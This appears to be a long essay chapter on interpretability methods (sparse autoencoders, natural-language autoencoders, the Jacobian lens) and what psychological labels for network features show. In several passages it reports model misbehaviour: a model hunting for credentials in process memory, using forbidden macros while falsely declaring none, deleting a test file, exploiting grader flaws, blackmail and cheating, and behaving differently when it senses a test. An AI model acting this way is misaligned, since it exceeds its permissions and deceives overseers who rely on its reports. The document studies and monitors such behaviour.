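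If a unit responds identically to every shuffle in a family, a proof needs to check only one of them. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and 24 of those move the top card to third place, so this could save a lot of checking. But *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that shortcomings in the coset account were an obstacle to turning this idea into a proof. It gives a fuller account of the same type of network and uses it to prove that most of the networks tested reach a meaningful level of accuracy. The coset account explained too little of the network to show that the answers must be right, although it had looked convincing as a description of what the units respond to.

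Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the black box in the addition networks. In their account, the layer of units estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each unit, and the area depends on the combined angle in the way the answer requires. They used only the weights to calculate an upper limit on the error in this estimate. A limit of 100 per cent or more would have been useless. For the four frequencies of their main network, the limits were between 48 and 70 per cent, while the actual errors were between 3 and 5 per cent. They say the gap remains because they don't fully understand how the rectangles fit the curve, so the proof also gives a rough measure of what their explanation lacks.

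They then trained 150 more networks with different random starting points. In 100 of the 151, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. For 82 per cent of the frequencies in those networks, the actual errors were below 10 per cent.

Nobody has carried this method far beyond such small tasks. Even in the networks that find the largest number, *Compact Proofs* identifies many small, patternless errors as a serious obstacle, because a proof has to treat them as if they all pushed in the worst direction. The errors may usually cancel out, but an explanation that ignores them can't show that they always will. The paper suggests settling for arguments about what typically happens, which would give up the guarantee for the rare inputs that worried Hendrycks and Hiscott.

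## Does naming a feature after a human concept say what the feature is?

Researchers who studied a network that does addition knew exactly what it had to compute, so they could predict a pattern in its activations before looking for it. Nobody can specify as precisely what a network that writes English has to compute, so researchers usually look for features in its activations first and name them afterwards. They name them after human concepts, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "unsafe and risky code".

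### From activations to a label

A sparse autoencoder works on an activation *a*, the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes at one point in a text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write its two halves in this form:

*f* = max(0, *W*₁*a* + *b*₁)

*â* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂.

The encoder, with weights *W*₁ and *b*₁, turns the activation into *f*, a much longer list with one number for the strength of each feature. The decoder, with weights *W*₂ and *b*₂, adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the activation as *â*. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following sum as small as possible on average:

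|*a* − *â*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).

The squared term is the error in the reconstructed activation. The other term is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the feature strengths, which keeps the number of features active at once small. Each feature's direction has a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the strongest features, often 32.

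Nothing in this formula refers to meaning, so the names have to come from a separate procedure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a typical one in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on activations from 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each feature in a sample, they collected the passages that activated it most and used a language network, Llama 3.1, to write a label for them. To score the label, they gave it back to Llama with new passages in which some words were marked, and Llama predicted whether the marked words activate the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. People can also write labels by hand, but an autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features.

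The most famous label comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic product. Anthropic reported that one feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also reported that Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge when the researchers turned the feature up, an intervention called steering.

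The label "Golden Gate Bridge" could assert any of three things:

- a correlation: the feature is active when the input is about the bridge;
- a causal role: changing the feature changes what the network writes about the bridge;
- an identity: the feature *is* the network's concept of the bridge.

The range of languages is good evidence that the feature correlates with the bridge, and steering is evidence that it plays a causal role, at least when researchers push the feature hard. But the correlation may hold in only one direction. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, an admiring reader objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. If a feature is active on 1,000 words but only the 50 strongest cases concern the bridge, the label will look perfect to anyone who reads only those 50.

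### Two runs on the same data

If features are the parts a network really uses, two autoencoders trained on the same network should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random numbers that training started from.

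They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other, choosing the pairing that made the partners as similar as possible overall. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A feature counted as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. This test is not strict, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but only 42 per cent of the features passed. On the larger network Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent did.

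The features without a true partner were not all noise. Paulo and Belrose give examples, which they chose to show labels that scored well in one run and, where the features differed, badly in the other:

| Similarity | Label in one run (score) | Label of its partner (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | The same (0.99) |
| 0.75 | Percent symbols (0.95) | The same (0.97) |
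| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Characters inside a longer word, often not English (0.56) |

Only one of these autoencoders would have given a researcher reason to think that the network has a part devoted to country names in Supreme Court citations. The feature's label is still a good description of when it is active, but it can't show that the network itself divides its activations this way.

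Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Larger autoencoders overlapped less than small ones. These results count against the explanation that the network uses more features than one autoencoder can hold, so that each run finds a different selection and more runs would gradually complete the list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of what the network "truly" uses. The result depends on the design. Autoencoders trained with the penalty in the formula above agreed better than those that keep a set number of features, and earlier studies with smaller autoencoders of that kind had found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. The question was still open in 2026, when *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*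 appeared with the subtitle "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether a high label score shows that a feature reflects something the network has learned. They took Pythia networks with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers, which left the networks unable to do anything useful with language. They then trained autoencoders on the networks' activations, labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels in the usual way.

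Labels for the untrained networks often scored about as well as those for the trained ones, especially when the networks were larger. In the control, a trained network received random noise in place of each word, with new noise every time the word appeared. Its labels scored little better than guesses, so the scoring method does detect something.

A feature may detect something quite simple. A network with random weights still receives the same starting numbers each time the word "tasks" appears, and it transforms them in a consistent way. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "tasks", and a label that mentions tasks will predict well when that feature responds. Many features in the random networks responded to single words in this way, such as "small" or "papers". The labels could also be strange. One feature responded most to "Stark" in the names of a town (Starkville),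 a company (Stark Raving Solutions) and a film character (Tony Stark), but Llama labelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

The trained networks also contained a kind of feature that the random networks lacked. In their later layers, features responded to a wider variety of words, and some of these features also had labels that scored well. Heap and colleagues argue that an average label score can't reveal this difference, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. They recommend that researchers routinely run the same analysis on a randomised network. The score also didn't reflect how well an autoencoder rebuilt the activations. One with very few features did clearly worse than the others, but its labels scored about the same.

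### Starts with S, except "short"

A label can also be wrong in a way that does not show in its best examples. Chanin and colleagues studied features for the first letter of a word, a property that is not open to dispute. They used Gemma 2 2B, a language network from Google, with autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published for it. One feature looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of cases it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was not active on "short", a word the network can spell.

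The autoencoder had another feature for "short" in all its forms, which carried the missing information. When the researchers switched this feature off, the network became much less likely to name S as the first letter. Switching it off had little effect if they had already removed the part of it that pointed in the "starts with S" direction. They call this *absorption*, because the specific feature has absorbed the general one.

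The training formula explains why absorption happens. Suppose the activation has just two numbers, one for "starts with S" and one for "is the word 'short'". The word "sun" gives (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1) because it also starts with S. A person would expect one feature along each axis. Rebuilding "short" would then take both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But if the "short" feature points along the diagonal, it can rebuild (1, 1) alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, while the "starts with S" feature stays at zero. The rebuilt activation is still perfect, and the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training favours the solution with the lower penalty, so the general feature learns to respond to every word that starts with S except "short".

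Chanin and colleagues built a small artificial example with known features to confirm this. The autoencoder recovered all the features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. They then found absorption in all of the several hundred autoencoders they tested on real language networks, and changing the number of features or how many are active at once did not eliminate it. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an autoencoder designed to learn general and specific features together, gives the example of a feature for female names that misses "Lily".

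Features also *split*. The autoencoders for Gemma had separate features for a capital L and a small l at the start of a word. This is harmless, because a person can recognise both. A case in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) is harder to interpret. On the task of completing sentences about Mary and John, a property of the sentence with only two possible values was split over ten or more features, each active on a small set of sentences with nothing recognisable in common. The paper suggests that the autoencoder may not have failed, because the property people had in mind may not belong to the most economical description of the activations. Features that always occur together can also be impossible to tell apart, because separating them does not help to rebuild the activations, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points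 out.

A simpler way to detect words that start with S is to collect examples with and without the property and train a *linear probe*, which finds the single direction in the activations that best separates them. Chanin and colleagues did this for all 26 letters, and no autoencoder's best features detected first letters as well as the probes did. The same problem would matter much more if the label were "deception", because a monitor built on that feature might miss some kinds of deception entirely, and the feature's best examples would not reveal this.

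### What the method is still for

The comparison with probes is somewhat unfair to autoencoders, because a probe learns from labelled examples, and labelling them requires knowing what to look for. One defence of autoencoders is the title of a 2025 paper by Kenny Peng and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. This division of labour seems fair. A feature that misses "short" is a bad detector of words that start with S, but a researcher could still get the idea from it that the network keeps track of first letters, and then train a probe to check.

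Anthropic still uses autoencoders in this way. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026), from June, call them a valuable tool and present a new variant. The company also used them while training Claude Mythos Preview, a network whose tests it reported in a system card. Anthropic chose features related to concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. During training, it regularly sampled records of the network's work and flagged those in which the activity of one of these features was in the top 1 per cent compared with a reference set. In one flagged record, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the network searched the file system for the criteria a program would use to grade its work.

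A feature labelled "manipulation" can be active when a network is only summarising a spy novel. Anthropic had to remove many flagged records in which the network was just reading about the concept, or writing fiction about a character who acted that way, before anybody read the rest. These false matches are a minor nuisance when the feature is used to pick out records worth reading, because a person then checks what the network did. Treating the active feature alone as proof that the network was manipulating someone would be a serious error.

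### The feature for unsafe and risky code

The card also describes an experiment on what such a feature does. A user had asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The network could not access the credentials it needed to sign. After the user insisted that it had signed changes before, it searched the file system for the credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, and peaked when the network proposed tools for reading that memory.

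From the label, one would guess that turning the feature up makes the network do more of this and that turning it down makes it do less. Anthropic's researchers tried both:

| Change to the feature | Hunting for credentials | What the network did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down | Less | Pursued the task by ordinary means, without considering the program's memory |
| Turned up | Less | Stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to go on |

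In some other situations that the card mentions only briefly, turning a feature up moderately made the unwanted action *more* frequent, and turning it up further made the network refuse. The effect therefore depends on the situation and the strength of the change, which are both missing from a two-word label.

Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent a forbidden action together with disapproval of it, so strengthening the feature slightly makes the action more salient, while strengthening it a lot triggers a refusal. As evidence, the company notes that the emotion directions most similar to this feature were all negative, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. However, the similarity was only 0.13, an angle of more than 80 degrees. The explanation fits the experiment, but the refusals support it much better than the names of these directions do.

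The card reports that suppressing a pattern can also make a network behave worse. When the researchers suppressed patterns associated with being tested, Mythos Preview cooperated more often with people who wanted to misuse it. They had derived these patterns without an autoencoder, by comparing activations on prompts that did and did not describe a test. Again, hardly anyone could have predicted this effect from the patterns' name. A feature's role need not stay fixed even within a single network, since the effects of individual features often changed during training.

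The evidence strongly supports the label "unsafe and risky code" as a description of what the feature responds to in this episode. As a description of what the feature causes, the label is true but incomplete, because the feature affects the search for credentials in a way that no one would predict from the label. The evidence does not show that the feature is the network's concept of unsafe code. A person who has that concept can recognise unsafe code, avoid it, write it on purpose for a demonstration and say what is wrong with a given line. To show that the feature is the network's version of the concept, researchers would have to find it at work in all these uses and rule out that another autoencoder would divide the activations differently.

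In Derman's terms, the label gives relative understanding. It lets readers apply what they already know about unsafe code to the feature, though some of that may be wrong for the feature. Without the label, we would still have a direction, a collection of texts that activate it, and a record of what happens at each steering strength. That description is clumsier, but a reader would have learned about the refusals from it.

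Labeling a feature also encourages claims about what the network knows. Anthropic was cautious about the hunt for credentials, writing that it had no clear evidence that the network knew its actions were explicitly wrong. It was less cautious in the summary of a later card, for Mythos 5, which states that its analyses indicate the network "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it performs them. A feature that is active during forbidden actions is some evidence for this, but "aware" is a stronger claim than any of the tests above could establish for one feature.

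### When another network writes the description

A label has to fit every case in which its feature is active, so it is usually short and vague. An *activation verbaliser* instead describes one activation at a time, in whole sentences. It is a language network that receives an activation from the network under study in place of a word, along with an instruction to describe what the activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic trains one without knowing the correct descriptions.

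They pair the verbaliser with a *reconstructor*, a network that reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Together the two form a natural language autoencoder, with English text where a sparse autoencoder has a list of features. If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstructor's attempt, training reduces the average of

|*h* − *R*(*z*)|².

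The researchers report the result as the share of variation explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1, and rebuilding activations from the descriptions gives an error of 0.3, then the descriptions explain 0.7 of the variation. Their finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

As with sparse autoencoders, the formula doesn't require the text to be meaningful. A verbaliser could in principle write gibberish that only the reconstructor can decode, and some early attempts did end in garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language network would be "thinking about" at that point, and they admit that this introduces unknown biases. Because the finished descriptions kept the style of Opus's summaries, their fluency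 isn't evidence about the activations.

The researchers also checked whether the descriptions contained hidden codes. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the sentences. But many of those sentences are false. For example, a text about Korean historical records was described as referring to a particular chronicle, which it did not. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true.

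These checks are possible because anyone can look up what the text said, but there is no such record of what the network "suspected" or "planned", which is what people want a verbaliser to report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser a black box and say it might draw conclusions that are not in the activation. A sparse autoencoder is less able to introduce such conclusions because it does little more than multiply and add.

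One way around the problem is to intervene. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbaliser's descriptions did. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Opus's activations at one point in the instructions. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change. This is evidence that the descriptions captured something Opus uses, though the researchers warn that Opus's behaviour in this test is brittle and that they could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public service.

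Another way to check the descriptions is to change the situation and see whether they change as they should. In only 2 of 50 records of ordinary programming work, the descriptions suggested that Opus took the task for a test. For 10 of 16 actual tests, they suggested this in more than 5 per cent of records, and in 7 of those 10 tests Opus never mentioned being tested. When the researchers rewrote test questions to sound more realistic, such descriptions became rarer or stayed equally rare. The researchers conclude that the measure moves in the right direction, but not that a figure of 20 per cent means the network was 20 per cent sure.

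Verbalisers can also be more useful than features. In one trial, an automated investigator examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that graded it, such as a bias towards chocolate in recipes. With a verbaliser, the investigator could find the underlying cause without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they supplied a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the grader. But the verbaliser had the advantage of starting as a copy of the network under investigation, so it may have mentioned the grader's flaws partly from what it had already learned rather than from the activation it was given. Its descriptions can still give an investigator a lead, but they are weaker evidence of what the activation contains.

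A person who reads such a description understands the English, but she can't follow how the verbaliser got from the activation to the sentence. Her position is much like that of Strevens's student, who knows on good authority that Kepler's laws follow from Newton's, but her source is less reliable because the verbaliser is known to produce false claims. In one case from the Mythos Preview card, the network used macros (small automated scripts) in a task that forbade them, and added a line of code declaring that it had used none. The verbaliser described this as a trick to mislead a grader. Anthropic did not test whether any such reasoning affected what the network wrote. In a similar case, where the network deleted a test file, the verbaliser's description again referred to grading, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for it. Anthropic accepted the verbaliser's description and suspected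 that its autoencoder was too small. That may be right, but the description is still a hypothesis, because the autoencoder result didn't support it and nobody fully understands how the verbaliser produced it.

Sometimes a hypothesis like this leads to an explanation that doesn't depend on the verbaliser. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. The idea that the user's first language was really Russian appeared repeatedly in the descriptions, even before anything in the question hinted at it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. Anyone can read those examples and see why a network trained on them might learn to detect signs of a foreign speaker. Training a version without them would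 show whether they were the whole cause.

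## What is shown when a network is said to plan, to feel or to have a workspace?

Programmers gave parts of their software psychological names long before anyone looked for features in a large network. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics". If a researcher hopes his program will understand stories and calls its main loop UNDERSTAND, readers credit the program with understanding before anyone has shown that the loop provides any. McDermott advised giving the loop a meaningless name, such as G0034, and then trying to convince people that the loop carries out some part of understanding.

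Researchers find the parts of a trained network rather than write them, so a psychological name for a part usually comes with some evidence. McDermott's advice is still a good way to weigh that evidence. One can call a pattern of activation G0034 instead of "a plan" or "desperation" and see how much of the claim remains.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) presents evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the network produced a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, which suggests that the network wasn't improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the network wrote a different line ending in "habit". They had found these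 features by tracing effects through a substitute network built from sparse features, a method that gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a similar result from the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, obtained with a different tool. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the network continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." Its activations already pointed towards "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced that part of the activations with the equivalent part for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" matters because that word comes before the rhyme. If the stored word had affected only the end of the line, the result would have been "coming light".

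Training rewards a network for predicting the next word, and the last word of a rhymed line is a good clue to the words before it, so a network that works out the last word early will predict better. This explains why the network stores the word, but it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that it does. One can also state the finding without mentioning plans by saying that, before a line begins, the activations carry a candidate for its last word, and the words leading up to it depend on that candidate. The claim would be just as informative if "plan" were replaced with an arbitrary label such as G0034.

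Like a human poet, the network lets a later word shape earlier ones, but unlike a poet, it can't cross out what it has written and start again. These experiments cover single lines of about six words, so they don't show whether a network prepares a whole stanza or an argument in the same way.

### Adding one way and explaining another

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two routes working in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, at around 92. The other works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Together they give 95. But when they asked the network how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying 1.

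Here the human concept led to a false prediction. Anyone who read the network's explanation as a pupil's account of her own working would have expected to find the network carrying a 1. The most likely explanation is that the network learned to add from many examples of sums, that it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and that nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method.

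The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, see even this failure as humanlike, since people also invent accounts of their own mental processes. In "choice blindness" experiments, for example, participants fail to notice that an experimenter has given them something other than what they chose, and may then justify a choice they never made. Dehaene and Naccache add that people report slow, step-by-step thinking more reliably, and that the parallel with networks isn't yet well documented.

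Networks seem to have something like slow steps. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, they could read 21, 42 and 49 from successively later layers. It would have been true to describe the calculation as three steps in that order, but a description of how the network performed each addition might still have been false. Whether the network would draw on these activations if asked to describe its steps is a separate question.

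### Emotions that change a ranking

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) chose 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each one, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. They ran the stories back through the network, averaged its activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in neutral text. This left one direction, or vector, for each emotion.

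The vectors respond to more than emotional words. Changing only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, from safe to dangerous, changed how active they were. To find out whether the vectors also affect behaviour, the researchers asked the network to choose between 64 activities in pairs and gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then added an emotion vector to the activations for the words of half the activities and repeated the comparisons:

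| Emotion vector | Correlation with the original ratings | Average change in rating when added |
|---|---|---|
| "Blissful" | 0.71 | +212 |
| "Hostile" | −0.74 | −303 |

On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gains 212 points would win about 77 per cent of its comparisons with a formerly equal activity, and one that loses 303 points would win about 15 per cent. Among the 35 vectors the researchers tried, those that correlated most strongly with the ratings also tended to change them most. The vectors also influenced how often the network attempted blackmail or cheated on a task.

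Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning behaviour that is modelled on that of people with an emotion and produced through a representation of that emotion. They stress that this doesn't imply any feeling. They also found no lasting activity corresponding to a mood in the AI assistant. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. The network can still use earlier activations to track which emotion belongs to whom.

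The preference experiment has a simpler explanation that doesn't require the network to have emotions. Adding the "hostile" vector to the words "format data into tables" may make the activity seem hostile, so the network ranks it lower. On this reading, the vector still represents hostility and affects the network's choices, but the hostility is attributed to the activity rather than to the network.

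The network therefore resembles people in how an emotion connects a situation with behaviour. It differs from them in having no mood and no body. The experiment with the ratings also does not show that the network has any of the pain or pleasure from which Spinoza built the emotions.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues set out to find whatever a network is able to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each of which gives the change in one number when another changes slightly. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has three steps:

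- For a given layer and position in a text, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations would change the network's final activations, both at that position and at every later one.
- They average these slopes over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one table, *J*, for the layer.
- They multiply by *W*, the fixed table that the network itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token.

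For an activation *h*, the lens gives

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)),

where "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The reading is a list of the tokens with the largest shares.

Averaging separates a pattern's general tendency to make the network say a word from its effect in one text. Suppose a pattern raises the score of "eight" by 0.9 in a question about spiders' legs but not in 99 other texts, and raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in all 100. Averaged over the 100 texts, the effect is 0.009 for "eight" and 0.3 for "spider", so the lens labels the pattern "spider".

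In one test, the network had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then measured how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

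Exchanging the animals might have worked only because the direction for "ant" happens to contain a little of "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. The layers where this worked best came later than those where exchanging the animals worked best, as one would expect if the network finds the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

The J-space is the part of the activations that can be built from a small number of these token directions, usually up to 25. It never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations. McDermott's complaint applies less directly to these words than to most labels, because a calculation selects them from the network's own vocabulary. People still decide which words on the list matter and what they mean together.

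### Workspaces in brains and networks

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that recognise faces, parse sentences or keep the body upright without our noticing. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all these processors, so that she can talk about it, reason with it or act on it.

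Dehaene and Naccache helped turn this into a theory about neurons. They locate the workspace in a network of cells with long fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. When a person becomes aware of a picture, activity in this network suddenly amplifies itself and spreads after about a quarter of a second. They call this ignition. A picture the person doesn't consciously see causes only a brief local response. The workspace can hold very little at once, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see someone dressed as a gorilla.

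This gives a list of properties to look for in a network, which one can sort much as Hesse sorted the properties of billiard balls and molecules:

| Property of the human workspace | What the researchers found in the network | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People can report its contents | Changing the J-space part of a concept put the new word among the five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, against 5% for the rest of the concept | Match |
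| Many processes can use the same content | Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent, but only 76 of 192 such exchanges worked | Partial match |
| Automatic processes do without it | A passage's language could change in the J-space without affecting how the network continued it | Match |
| Contents enter suddenly | A blend of two countries turns into one or the other about 38% of the way through the layers | Partial match |
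| It holds three or four items | About 25 token directions, but only about six unrelated words from a list | Unclear |
| It connects specialised modules | No evidence either way about separate modules | Untested |
| Loops of activity sustain it | A single pass through the layers, with loops only through the text the network writes | Mismatch |
| It belongs to a creature with a body and lasting personal memories | Neither | Mismatch |

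The experiments on automatic processes are the most impressive. The network read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The network then identified the language as French, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and translated "hello" as "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. So the network must have another representation of the language, which it uses to write.

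A similar test used line length. To break lines in the right place, a network has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. The lens showed no numbers while the network was doing this, and swapping numbers in the J-space didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest token directions at every position, over a range of layers. When they used the widest range, the network could answer hardly any questions that needed an unspoken step, like the one about the spider, but it could still judge whether a review was positive and find an answer in a given text. It did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working, perhaps because the written text then held what the J-space would otherwise have held.

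Gurnee and colleagues admit that the lens has large gaps. It can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its readings make no sense. A reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The researchers don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, and they take no position on whether a network has experiences.

### A set, a stream or a workspace?

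Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims in their response. The weakest is that a network has a *set* of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. A stronger claim is that these form a single *stream*, in which shared mechanisms control which representations enter and what effects they have. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, connecting separate modules.

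Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for the set is strong and the evidence for the stream is inconclusive. The J-space directions influence unusually many other parts of the network, but this may be partly a result of the method, because the lens selects directions for their influence on the network's output. Directions selected this way could have many connections without belonging to a single system.

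Neel Nanda replaces the workspace with a plainer idea that he calls a "cognitive space". A network that calculates (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to store the 7 somewhere between layers. If many circuits may need a stored value, it is efficient to store it in the same direction each time. Since networks often output the results they compute, those directions will tend to line up with words. Nanda reproduced the main results on another company's network, Qwen 3.6 27B, and finds the evidence for such a space overwhelming, but he gives no strong opinion on whether it resembles a workspace in the brain. His term is close to what McDermott asked for, since it adds little to what the experiments support.

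### What the human concepts predicted

If the plain description covers the results, the comparison with people needs another justification. It could still be useful if it leads researchers to experiments they would not otherwise have tried.

Some of the best cases came from Dehaene and Naccache, who read a draft and suggested tests that psychologists use on people. In one, a person has to avoid a response that comes to mind automatically. The network was given a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for "France" from the earlier workspace layers. The network could still name France when required, but it failed about five times as often as before when it had to avoid France. Nanda's account, in which stored values are there to be used in later steps, would not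 have suggested looking for a representation that the network needs in order not to give an answer.

Another suggested test was based on experiments in which people need awareness to connect two events separated by a pause. The network saw sequences in which the first word determined the last. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the network worse at connecting the two words when other words came between them, but not when they were adjacent.

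The evidence for ignition is weaker than it first looks. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for it in their first draft, and Gurnee and colleagues then found that blends of two countries do settle on one. But the whole activation also settles, and the J-space does so only somewhat more sharply. The human theory predicted this result correctly, but Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that reached a similar one without it. Janiak and others had found such sharp boundaries in the middle layers, using different methods and for different reasons.

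The most useful prediction was that if a network reasons silently with things it could say, training it to say different things should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short reflections on ethical principles when interrupted in the middle of a task. They tested it without interruptions, on cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 token directions related to ethics and reflection, it rose back to 0.22. The experiment follows from the claim that reporting and reasoning share the same directions. That claim can be stated without mentioning consciousness, but the researchers arrived at it through workspace theory.

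Emotion words help in a similar way. The label "desperate" gives a researcher a reason to ask whether a direction makes blackmail more likely, which the label G0034 does not. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, describes emotions as a compact vocabulary for situations, feelings and behaviour. The same vocabulary also leads to wrong guesses, as it did with the feature for unsafe code. Words taken from human life are a good source of hypotheses about networks, as long as researchers test those hypotheses.

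### Can the words become literal?

Psychological words can pass Derman's test when they describe people, as they do in Spinoza's theory of the emotions, because they keep their meaning when every comparison is deleted. They start as comparisons when applied to networks, because readers know about plans and fears from people. But a word can stop depending on a comparison. Calling the heart a pump once likened it to a machine, but is now a plain description, because a pump is anything that moves a fluid by mechanical action, as the heart does.

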